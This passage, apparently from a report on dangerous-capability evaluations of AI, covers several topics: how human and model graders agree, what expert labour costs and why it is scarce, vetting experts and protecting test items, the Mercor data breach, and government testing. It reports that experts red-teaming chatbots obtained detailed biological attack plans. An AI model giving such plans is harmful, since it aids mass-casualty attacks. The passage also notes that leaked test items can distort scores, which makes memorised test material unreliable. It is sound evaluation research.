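The field itself may also be uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found that biosecurity experts disagree widely about how much danger AI adds and what to do about it. More training would not settle these disagreements. Discussion might produce agreement, but only because the most senior or confident person persuaded the others. Liu, Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. This makes sense for a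 test of research skills, but in a dangerous-capability test it would remove the questions on which the field is divided, and some of those may matter most.

Testers can learn why graders disagree by asking them for brief reasons and having them regrade some of the same answers a few weeks later. A grader who contradicts her own earlier score was probably unsure about a borderline answer. If many graders split over one criterion, its wording is probably unclear. When specialists understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the testers should publish the range of scores and leave the disagreement unresolved.

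### Published agreement figures

Agreement varies widely even between closely related subjects. For *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers used a rubric to grade 237 AI answers to questions from a software security course. Their kappa was 0.41 on these answers and 0.42 on 365 answers from a second dataset, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements. If about half the answers had passed, a kappa of 0.41 would mean the graders disagreed on roughly three answers in ten.

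The Linux exam's graders agreed far more closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949 across 1,200 student answers. That coefficient counts near misses as partial agreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The material also differs, since a teacher can anticipate the answers to an exam on Linux commands, while an explanation of a security flaw can be partly right in many ways. Plans for attacking a network are probably more like the explanation.

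In biology, eight experts checked the model graders' work for *LabCompiler*, with two experts independently scoring each sampled answer. Their average scores differed from the model graders' by between −1.6 and +1.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Close averages are some evidence that a model's overall score is accurate, but they don't show that the graders agreed on individual answers. If the experts passed one half of the answers and the model grader passed the other half, both averages would be 50% even though they disagreed on every answer.

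Chemistry has the least evidence. Twelve chemists graded plans in the Amazon study, which published no coefficient for any domain.

### Checking model graders against experts

The usual way to check a model grader is to compare how closely it agrees with human graders to how closely they agree with each other.

The results depend heavily on the kind of answer being graded. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) covers short answers that graders only have to compare with a reference answer. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and graders mark the answers criterion by criterion. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the human graders wrote their own rubrics for business cases before scoring the answers.

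| Material | Agreement between people | Model grader with people | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers with a reference | 0.95 | 0.93 and 0.97 | Cohen's kappa | *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* |
| Entrance exam answers | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 | Cohen's kappa | *BLUEX v2* |
| Linux exam answers | 0.95 | 0.89 (best model) | Intraclass correlation | *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* |
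| Business cases | 46.7% | 40% | Share of score pairs within ten points | *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* |

On short answers, the model grader is about as good as a second human grader. On the entrance exam, it disagreed with people on 10.5% and 13% of criteria, about twice as often as they disagreed with each other. In the business result, it agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it is reliable, because more than half of the pairs of human scores were over ten points apart.

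Testers need to check a model grader on each new rubric, because tasks that people find easy to grade can be hard for models. Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored short answers, many of them written by children. How hard human experts found a task had no observed effect on how well the models scored it, and some of the tasks that people found easiest were the hardest for the models.

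#### Long answers in biology

In December 2024, UK AISI described its petunia task, for which Pencharz and colleagues had a model grader score each answer ten times and used the median. They planned to give two experts five answers per task, drawn at random from those that scored at least 5 out of 10, which counted as feasible. The experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked.

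A common reason the model grader and the experts disagreed was that the rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Many answers mentioned only a generic vector. The model grader tended to accept these answers, whereas the experts followed the rubric strictly. Pencharz and colleagues were not sure the requirement was necessary. If the experts thought it was, they could state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Otherwise, they could delete the requirement.

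The experts saw only answers that the model grader had approved, so this check could show that the grader was too lenient but not that it had rejected good plans. Pencharz and colleagues know that it can make both errors. It gives a low score to an answer that uses a valid method missing from the rubric, and it sometimes credits an answer with information that isn't there. Repeating the grading ten times doesn't solve this, because the same model is likely to repeat the same mistake. They also suggest using graders from different companies, which makes the errors more independent.

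After several rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions, the grader's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, but little of that work carried over to the next task. *HelpBench* likewise refined its criteria until the match with human scores stopped improving. Such tuning can overfit a grader to one small set of answers, so the final check should use answers that played no part in the tuning. In July 2025, AISI published a statistical framework that assesses the reliability of model graders as part of the main analysis.

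RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had more encouraging results. It reported preliminary evidence that a model grader matched experts in scoring answers about laboratory methods, and called for a more rigorous study.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) later tested other graders on 48 of the biology answers from that work, each of which three doctoral biologists had scored. They measured each grader's error as the distance from the biologists' average score, as a percentage of the scale. The best model grader, GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric, had an average error of 12.0%, compared with 18.7% for three research assistants with at most introductory college biology. When they allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage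 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This shows that a good model grader is about as accurate as people without expertise, but not that it can replace a biologist, since the study did not measure how far a single biologist's grades would be from the average of other biologists' grades. Accuracy also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 26.3% with the same plain rubric, worse than the research assistants. Asking it about one criterion at a time reduced this to 15.5%, but did not help GPT-4.1.

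The answers in that test came from Mistral-7B, a small model far weaker than GPT-4.1. Its mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of a leading model today.

#### Known biases

Dev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model graders may prefer answers written by the same model, longer answers, or, when comparing two answers, the one in a certain position. The study of short answers tested whether its grader favored its own model's answers, and found that it agreed with people about equally well on those and on another model's. But short answers leave little room for style, so the bias could still appear in long plans.

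Leniency was the main error on both the entrance exam and the petunia task. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the better kind of error for a test that ranks models, because a grader that is equally generous to all of them leaves their order unchanged. A dangerous-capability test usually compares a score with a fixed threshold, so leniency makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This is acceptable when the aim is to rule out a danger, because a model that fails with a generous grader would also fail with a strict one. But a high score from a lenient grader needs confirmation from experts.

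### When the model knows more than the grader

All these checks treat expert scores as correct. Dev and colleagues warn that human graders make mistakes too, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that human graders may lack the relevant knowledge. The problem grows as models improve. Several models have outscored every expert who took SecureBio's tests, and experts from a similar pool would have to grade those models' longer answers.

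Suppose a grader is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time would then score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and a perfect model would score 80%. A ten-point improvement would therefore look like six points, and the perfect model would still appear to have a lot of room to improve. Adding graders would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if the model used a method that none of them knew.

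A grader can also accept a wrong answer because it is fluently written, particularly if she works in a neighbouring field. Testers could let the model explain its reasoning to a sceptical grader. This would help her recognise an unfamiliar but valid method, but it would also give the model more chance to persuade her to accept a bad one. Asking the model for published sources is safer because she can check them herself, though much tacit knowledge has no source to cite.

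Dividing the grading among specialists sometimes helps, because a biologist who can't judge a whole plan may still be able to judge the steps that involve her own technique. But someone has to decide whether the steps fit together, and few people may know enough to do that.

Agreement between graders can't reveal these errors, because graders who make the same mistake still agree. To measure accuracy, testers need some answers whose outcomes they know. They could mix in harmless protocols that a laboratory has run, including some that failed, and see how often graders can tell which ones worked. They could also carry out a few of the AI-written petunia plans that graders called feasible. Graders who did well on these checks would deserve more trust on hazardous plans that use the same techniques, though nobody could test their judgement of the attack itself.

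## What expert labour costs and why it is scarce

Checking graders takes more hours from specialists who may already be writing questions or taking baseline tests. Test-makers seldom publish how hard these specialists were to find or what their work cost in total, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with researchers and from job ads.

### Interviews with 16 researchers

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies of language models or were running one. The RAND-led team started with the people who wrote ten studies found in a literature search, researchers at four AI developers, and the people who wrote other studies that two senior team members knew about. Each interviewee then suggested one or two more people (snowball sampling). The team contacted 53 people in all and reports a participation rate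 of 32.08%. That rate would mean 17 participants, whereas 16 out of 53 is about 30%.

The interviewees described 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Most researchers recruited whomever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

Researchers described two obstacles to recruitment. The first is that nobody can hire real attackers, so students or professionals with different motives stand in for them. The second is that other people are available but too expensive. One researcher wanted to study practising lawyers but settled for law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly".

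Defining a qualified participant was also difficult, because skill with AI affects the result as much as subject knowledge does. An interviewee from an AI company expected AI to give little uplift to someone who had never used it, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice. Two studies run a year apart could therefore get different results even with identical entry requirements.

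The interviewers asked about drop-out, but the paper mentions retention mainly as a reason some researchers prefer small, carefully chosen groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used both a small group and a larger one. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, most of them as in-person staff on hourly pay. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically completed one coding task each. A group of ten is easier to supervise and retain, but one unusual person has a large effect on its average.

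Interviews like these can identify problems but can't measure how common they are. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. Snowball sampling also tends to find people who know each other. Later interviewees often named people already on the list, which Paskov and colleagues take as a sign that the field is small. A close-knit group within a larger field would produce the same pattern.

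The team interviewed the researchers who do the recruiting. They can report that specialists turned them down, but may not know why. The team also excluded studies that only compare people with AI, so applying its findings to expert baselines is an extrapolation. That extrapolation seems reasonable for recruitment, since both kinds of study compete for the same specialists' time.

### Published pay

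Evaluators have advertised rates for writing and attempting tasks, but the closest public prices for grading come from marketplaces that hire specialists on contract for AI companies. One Mercor listing, *Molecular Biologist* (2026), offered biologists with doctorates $105 an hour to judge AI-written biology and give feedback on it. Mercor doesn't say in its notices whether any of the work involves dangerous-capability tests.

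| Work | Offer | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests of autonomous AI | £100–200 per development hour, if the task is accepted | November 2024 | AI Security Institute |
| Writing tasks for AI agents | $300 for each hour a professional would need to solve the task | Undated, now paused | METR |
| Attempting software and security tasks | $100 an hour plus bonuses | Probably winter 2024–25 | METR |
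| Attempting security tasks | Up to $100 an hour, or unpaid | Early 2026 | Lyptus Research |
| Evaluating models in biology, physics or chemistry | $35–60 an hour | September 2025 | Mercor |
| Work for biologists with doctorates | $60–70 an hour | January 2026 | Mercor |
| Reviewing AI-written biology | $105 an hour | May 2026 | Mercor |

The apparent rapid rise in biology rates may partly reflect differences between the jobs, since the $35–60 notice was also open to doctoral students and some people with master's degrees. In January 2026, a doctorate in biology earned no obvious premium at Mercor, which offered social scientists with doctorates the same $60–70 as biologists and offered credit clerks $60–80.

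There is little pay data specific to chemistry. aitrainer.work, a third-party job list, shows $130–230 an hour for part-time chemistry researchers at Mercor. The site labels this range an estimate, so it is much weaker evidence than an employer's own job notice.

The word "expert" can also cover much cheaper labour. For *M2-Verify* (2026), a test of whether scientific claims match the evidence, researchers recruited 92 "domain experts" with graduate degrees through the survey platform Prolific and paid them an average of $14 an hour. They averaged about 2,524 approved submissions on the platform, so they were experienced at online tasks. Their degrees matched a broad field such as medicine or science, but a degree at that level of generality would not be enough to troubleshoot a particular virus culture.

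#### What people actually earn

A person's actual hourly earnings can differ greatly from the advertised rate. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour for attempting tasks, plus bonuses based on the average time that baseliners took. Anyone who succeeded got another $50 per hour of that average time, and the fastest person to succeed got a further $100 per hour of it.

Suppose a task takes eight hours on average. The fastest baseliner succeeds in five and earns $500 in basic pay and $1,200 in bonuses, or $340 an hour. Another succeeds in twelve hours and earns $1,600, or about $133 an hour. A third gives up after twelve hours and earns $100 an hour. The bonuses reward speed, but someone with no chance of being fastest still earns more in total by working longer.

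Bonuses also give people a reason to cheat. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Zhang and colleagues relied partly on hourly pay instead, arguing that staff with no performance pay had little reason to use forbidden AI tools. But staff paid this way also have less reason to try hard, as with ABC-Bench's baseliners.

Bounties put the financial risk of failure on the task's author. The UK's AI Security Institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each finished task that met its criteria. An author who would earn £150 an hour if her task were accepted, and who has a 50% chance of acceptance, can expect an average of £75 an hour. She may also have spent unpaid time on a proposal, although authors who reached the building stage received £2,000 for computing costs.

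METR based its bounty for each task on how long a professional would take to solve it. An eight-hour task would earn its author $2,400, or $80 an hour if she spent 30 hours writing and testing it. An author who could build long tasks quickly would earn much more per hour.

Contractors also pay for things that an employer would normally provide. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for AI in security operations, multiplies salaries by 1.43 to cover payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions and paid leave. By that measure, $100 an hour on contract is worth about as much as a salary of $70 an hour. *Bounty*, METR's earlier call for tasks, uses the example of a professional who earns about $200,000 a year in the San Francisco area. That is roughly $100 an hour before benefits, so METR's basic rate would be a pay cut for that professional.

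Company-wide averages are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, which would be about 23,000 hours of work daily. But its job notices ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, so the average is a poor guide to biologists' pay. Rates can also fall between projects. In VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, a contractor describes moving to a new Mercor project with almost identical tasks for $5 less an hour. A Mercor spokeswoman called the contractors' claims inaccurate.

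### A cost formula

For a test with *N* finished items and one hourly rate *w*, the labour cost is roughly

*C* = *Nw* [(*a* + *r*) / *s* + *b* + *g*]

Here *a* and *r* are the hours spent writing and reviewing each draft, *s* is the share of drafts accepted, and *b* and *g* are the baselining and grading hours per finished item. Dividing by *s* adds the cost of rejected drafts, since authors and reviewers must be paid for those too.

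The inputs in this example are all illustrative. A test has 100 open-ended laboratory questions, and every expert is paid $100 an hour. Each draft question takes four hours to write and two to review, and 60% of drafts are kept, a slightly lower share than in SecureBio's virology test. Five baseliners spend half an hour on each question. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question on the question sets they used. The model also answers each question five times, and two graders spend six minutes on each of the ten answers to a question.

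| Work | Hours per finished item | Hours for 100 items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | 10 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Baselines | 2.5 | 250 | $25,000 |
| Grading | 2 | 200 | $20,000 |
| Total | 14.5 | 1,450 | $145,000 |

Rejected drafts account for $40,000 of the total. If only 30% of drafts survived, writing and review would cost $200,000 and the whole test $245,000. A strict filter can therefore cost more than the human baseline.

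Grading is one of the smaller costs at first, but it recurs with every new model. Half of the $20,000 pays for grading the model's answers, so each additional model costs another $10,000. After ten more models, grading would have cost as much as writing the test. Using AI models as graders saves most of this money, which explains much of their appeal despite their errors.

Baselines are the largest expense for long tasks. METR's time-horizon study used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts, or 62%. Some of the remaining attempts were on tasks outside the study, so the true success rate was probably higher. At a 62% success rate, getting three successful attempts at an eight-hour task would take about 39 hours of paid work, including the failed attempts. At $100 an hour, baselines for 100 such tasks would cost about $386,000 before bonuses.

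The formula leaves out the staff who find and screen experts, any marketplace fee, and secure equipment. Screening alone can be expensive. METR paid applicants for a trial task of up to eight hours, so each rejected applicant could cost up to $800 if it paid the usual rate.

### Why specialists are scarce

The 1,450 hours in the example, about 36 working weeks, have to come in small amounts from many people, most of whom have other jobs. One person could work that many hours in a year but could not do the job properly, because the questions cover different specialties and nobody should set the baseline on questions she has written.

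Suppose 60 people in the world know a certain virus technique well. If 30% agree to help, the same share that agreed to an interview with Paskov and colleagues, that gives 18 people. If six write questions, four review them and two grade the answers, six remain to take the test as the human baseline, too few to show how a model compares with the whole field. The real share might be lower, because a difficult exam is a bigger request than an hour's interview about one's own research.

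The next version of the test will be harder to staff, because baseliners who have seen the old questions can't attempt them as if they were new, and authors may remember the old questions when they write replacements. Specialists can change roles between versions, but test developers must take care to keep them away from material they already know.

Harder tests also require more experienced people, who are scarcer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 models could complete apprentice-level security tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025, models had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. For baseliners, testers therefore had to replace recent graduates with senior professionals, who have better-paid alternatives.

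AI companies also compete for these experts. The biologist in Mercor's May 2026 notice would help improve training data. If she also wrote dangerous-capability questions, her ideas might enter the training of the model being tested, even if she copied no questions. A tester could refuse to hire anyone who does such work, but this would exclude some of the people most experienced in judging AI answers.

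Payment from a developer creates another conflict of interest, since a grader may hope for more work from the company. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on the organisation, but METR then has to fund its experts from other sources.

Confidentiality makes the work less attractive to academics, whose careers depend on publications. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that a contract can protect the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a developer for access may lack the bargaining power to demand it. Security clearance can also delay work on the most sensitive topics.

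Some experts may also worry about their reputations. A virologist may not want colleagues to associate her with bioweapons, or may fear that her name will make a weak safety claim look credible. In April 2026, SFist summarised a New York Times report on a small group of biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said publicly that the safeguards a company had added after his testing were insufficient. Such criticism is valuable, but developers who dislike it may hire more discreet experts for later tests.

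### Who ends up in the sample

These pressures limit testers to experts who are available and willing. In a hypothetical field, a quarter of the specialists are senior, and 5% of seniors accept an invitation to take part, compared with 20% of juniors. If testers invite 100 seniors and 300 juniors, five seniors and 60 juniors take part. A model that beats every junior and no senior would beat 75% of the field but 92% of the sample.

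The bias can also go the other way. METR ignored credentials and selected people by their results on a sample task. This method screens out weak performers and admits talented people without degrees, so METR's baseliners may be better than the average professional.

Effort matters most on long tasks. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR puts little emphasis on its data on how reliably people succeed, because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Some people who could have finished probably stopped early, so their failures are a poor measure of their skill.

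Visa rules also exclude some experts. Mercor's job notice for a *Science Expert* excluded people on the H-1B visa for skilled foreign workers and foreign graduates on a temporary work permit called STEM OPT. The notice also offered referrers 20% of a recruit's earnings, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate. Referral payments help recruiters find people quickly, but friends often trained in the same laboratories, so their answers are less independent than those of strangers.

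Even the example answer in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard relies on connections, recruiting its fictional experts through a contractor's existing network, referrals by other participants and direct approaches to published authors. Stating these routes helps readers guess who is missing from the group. Testers could make this easier by reporting how many junior and senior people they invited and how many of each accepted.

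### Ways to find more experts

Recruiting at conferences worked for SecureBio's virology test, but conferences attract active academics with travel money and are a poor way to find industrial technicians or retired weapons specialists. Recruiters also have to make a separate trip for each specialty.

Several developers could share a panel of experts. Some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured shared libraries of tasks because of the "huge economies of scale". If five developers split the $100,000 for writing and review in the example, each would pay $20,000. They would also avoid vetting the same people separately. But the panel's blind spots would carry over to every developer's tests, and a leaked question would damage them all. Paskov and colleagues also warn that shared libraries may lead researchers to focus on what is easy to measure.

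Public bounties reach people the staff don't know. The AI Security Institute extended the deadline for its bounty because interest was higher than expected. It asked for a design first so that applicants would not build a whole task around an unsuitable idea. Staff still had to review every submission and advise the successful applicants. Secrecy is a larger problem, because a public call for pathogen questions would reveal what the testers worry about and invite strangers to write down hazardous details. The institute and METR both used their bounties to request tasks for autonomous agents, which are safer to discuss openly.

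Hiring specialists as staff solves the problem of keeping them. UK AISI employs experts in biology and cybersecurity and also works with government security bodies. Its job notice *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* describes staff building tests themselves. But an employee on $100 an hour costs about $286,000 a year with benefits, nearly twice as much as the whole example test, so hiring makes sense only if there is steady work. A few employees also can't cover every specialty, and another UK AISI job notice, *Cyber Security researcher*, mentions coordinating outside experts as well as internal ones. Staff who build the tests can't serve as fresh baseliners, and their practical skills may fade once they leave the laboratory.

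AI agents can save some expert time before a study begins. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using them to try out instructions and find faulty tasks. An agent may not be confused by the same things as a person, though, so a short trial with a few people is still necessary.

Baselining only some of the questions reduces the expert hours needed. In the example, testing experts on 30 of the 100 questions would cut the baseline cost from $25,000 to $7,500. If the testers choose the 30 at random, the experts' average score is still a fair estimate of their average on all 100, although its standard error could be about 1.8 times as large. Choosing the questions that are easiest to find experts for would bias the result.

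That bias is hard to avoid when few people have the skills for the hardest tasks. In the podcast episode *47* (AXRP, 2026), METR researcher David Rein described one such task, which is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old method of fingerprinting data. A solver has to know the published attacks and adapt them. Rein thought METR had estimated the human time for this task without a baseline. He also said that making good use of failed attempts would need more people per task. Testers with a small budget should therefore reserve some of it for the hardest tasks, even if several easy ones then have no baseline.

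## Vetting experts and protecting hazardous test material

The few people who can write the hardest test questions tend to know things that testers don't want to spread. A former weapons scientist knows at which step most attempts fail, and a reader could learn from a precise question about that step where to concentrate his effort. The more closely a question matches real practice, the more he can learn from it.

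A leak also damages the test. AI developers train models on text from the web, so an item that someone posts online may enter the next model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-item test, and 20 items leak with their answers, including 10 it could already solve. If the model has memorised all 20, it scores 60 instead of 50 and looks more dangerous than it is. A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer might use the leaked items to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model would then refuse the test items but still help someone who asked a slightly different question.

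Some experts hold secrets that the law forbids them to share. A scientist who has left a government weapons programme can't put secrets she learned there into a question for a private company. If she is grading a plan and fails it for a secret reason, she can't write the reason down, so a colleague without access to the secret can't check her judgement. She may decide to avoid the subject, which leaves the testers with people who know less about it.

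### Checks on people and rules for material

Identity and background checks confirm an applicant's identity and career history. The résumé checks for ABC-Bench were a light version of this. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI admits only vetted applicants to a $50,000 bounty programme for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards. These checks can catch an impostor, but a qualified person with bad intentions and a clean record would probably pass.

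Some employers have already done part of this vetting. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to build on drug companies' existing protocols for dangerous biological material when deciding who may use advanced models for science. Test organisers could rely on the same protocols when they hire experts, but an employer that trusts someone to handle a virus has not necessarily checked how well that person protects sensitive information.

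An expert who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to disclose certain information. If she breaks that promise, the company can sue her, but suing can't make the information secret again. The company largely decides what the agreement covers, so it can use the agreement to keep embarrassing results secret as well as hazardous ones.

Security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with official secrets. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a British job notice that closed in September 2026, requires the virologist to pass the check known as SC and undergo Developed Vetting, a higher level. Applicants for SC should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, while Developed Vetting typically requires about ten years' residence. The institute sponsors applicants who have no clearance, though it lists an existing one as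 an advantage.

A government classifies a document by marking it as secret, then shows it only to people who have the right clearance and need it for their work. A company can restrict access to its test questions, but it can't classify them. Nuclear weapons are a special case, because US officials treat information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A private test-maker could therefore break the law by writing a very good question about weapon design, even without having seen a secret document.

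Clearance reduces an already small pool of experts. In the earlier example of a virus technique that only 60 people know well, 18 agreed to help. If a quarter of those 18 had lived in Britain for ten years, only four or five could expect to qualify for Developed Vetting. They would have to write, review, attempt and grade the questions among themselves, so nobody could serve as an independent baseliner. Hiring people who already have clearance is quicker, but it favours former government scientists, who may share the same training and assumptions.

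Vetting for loyalty doesn't remove financial conflicts. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his shares after joining, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. An expert whose conflict comes from consulting for a developer may have to give up that work.

### Protecting the items

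Test-makers can leave out the most hazardous topics, as SecureBio did with a small amount of virology. Users of the test must then infer a model's skill on the omitted topics from its skill on related ones. This inference can fail if the developer has filtered hazardous papers out of the training data. The model could then do well on the test but badly on the omitted topics, so its score would exaggerate the danger.

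Harmless stand-ins, such as the petunia task, have a similar weakness. If models' scores on a stand-in had a correlation of 0.8 with their scores on the real task, the stand-in would leave 36% of the variation in the real scores unexplained. Measuring that correlation requires running the hazardous test that the stand-in was meant to replace. A government laboratory could do this privately and publish only the correlation.

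Even a government can't fully test every dangerous capability. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times (in an article republished by The Irish Times) that "you can't test biology end to end", because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. Testers can, however, run a whole cyberattack on a simulated network.

Organisers can also split a task so that no contributor sees the whole. One specialist writes about growing a harmless microbe, another about storing it and a third about equipment, and only a small core team knows how the parts fit together. However, this means nobody outside the core team can judge the complete plan. Suppose five experts each give their own step a 90% chance of success. If failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds 59% of the time. The figure could be as high as 90% if the same plans tend to fail at every step,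 or as low as 50% if no plan fails at more than one step. An expert who sees only one step can't tell which figure is closest.

Private storage keeps test questions from the public, but not always from the developer of the model being tested. When testers send a question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives it and could keep a copy. Testers can ask the developer to promise not to store their questions, or they can run the model on their own computers. The second option would require the developer to give them the model's weights, which are among its most valuable assets.

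The US standards agency, NIST, takes the private approach with its AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the platform would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the data sequestered, meaning NIST keeps it apart from public material. This helps stop models from scoring well by memorising answers, but outsiders can't check for faulty questions the way FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam.

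Developers often withhold the prompts too, the exact instructions they gave the model. This may be sensible if the prompts describe a harmful project or a way around the safeguards. But readers then can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from poor instructions, and other testers can't repeat the test.

Every additional copy of a private test increases the chance of a leak. If ten organisations each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of it, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Shared panels and question libraries save money (see the previous section) but create more copies.

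### The breach at Mercor

Contractors that recruit experts for AI companies are an obvious place for such a leak. Mercor, the marketplace whose pay rates appear in the previous section, has clients including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. The intruder got in through malicious code hidden in LiteLLM, a tool that many software developers use to connect their programs to AI models.

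What else the intruder took is much less certain. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, described unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed clients' datasets and information about their secret projects. Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorts companies, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and its June letter covers only personal information.

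There is therefore no public confirmation that any dangerous-capability test leaked, and most of Mercor's projects probably have nothing to do with weapons. But the confirmed part still matters for testers, because a list of people with their specialities and contact details would help anyone who wanted to find, deceive or pressure a virologist. Thorough vetting makes this worse, because a breach could also expose the identity documents and employment histories that the recruiter collected.

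By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach, according to *USA*, an extract from Bindley's (2026) Wall Street Journal report. Experts who read about such lawsuits may be less willing to give a recruiter their details. A test organiser could reduce the damage from a breach by storing experts' names separately from their questions and deleting identity documents after checking them.

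### What David Relman could disclose

The case of David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, shows how a confidentiality agreement works in practice. An AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, while he was on his laptop in his home office, the chatbot gave him a detailed plan for a biological attack. He called the company's added safeguards insufficient. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account.

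Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name and other specifics because they might inspire an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing his confidentiality agreement with its maker. Naming the chatbot would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would let customers, officials and other scientists ask the company what it had fixed.

Without the name, nobody outside can repeat Relman's test or find out whether the product is still on sale. The company can't publicly defend itself without identifying itself, and its competitors fall under suspicion too. His account is good evidence that at least one company's outside tester disagreed with it about safety, but weak evidence about how dangerous the chatbot was, because readers have only his judgement of a conversation they can't see.

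Other scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of their own conversations with chatbots, and it showed transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One expert called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, and Google's own biologists had judged the conversations with its model harmless. Neither the newspaper nor the companies want to publish the details in dispute.

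A newspaper can serve as a trusted go-between in such cases, but it chooses which experts to ask, and those experts know where the transcripts came from and don't grade them against a rubric. This newspaper was also suing OpenAI over copyright. One scientist shared a conversation only on condition of anonymity because he feared professional reprisal. Experts may therefore have reasons to keep quiet even without a confidentiality agreement.

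### Who may see what in government testing

Governments can handle secrets that a company or newspaper can't. In the United States, most of this work runs through a small centre at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

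NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering pre-release testing. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts with security clearance could use secret questions there, but a developer's employees without clearance might not be allowed to read their own model's answers.

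The centre can draw on specialists from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members came from the Departments of Energy, Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says the taskforce has continued to expand since 2025.

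The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and employs people who may lawfully discuss weapon design. Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks. A company can hardly build a realistic test for these risks alone, so it depends on what officials are allowed to tell it about the results.

The NSA has a key role in a newer voluntary testing programme and wants access to all AI models. But its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore can't count the models that the programme misses.

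UK AISI employs about 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. The New York Times reports that AISI has no regulatory power, so it relies on developers' cooperation, and that developers don't tell it how they train their leading models.

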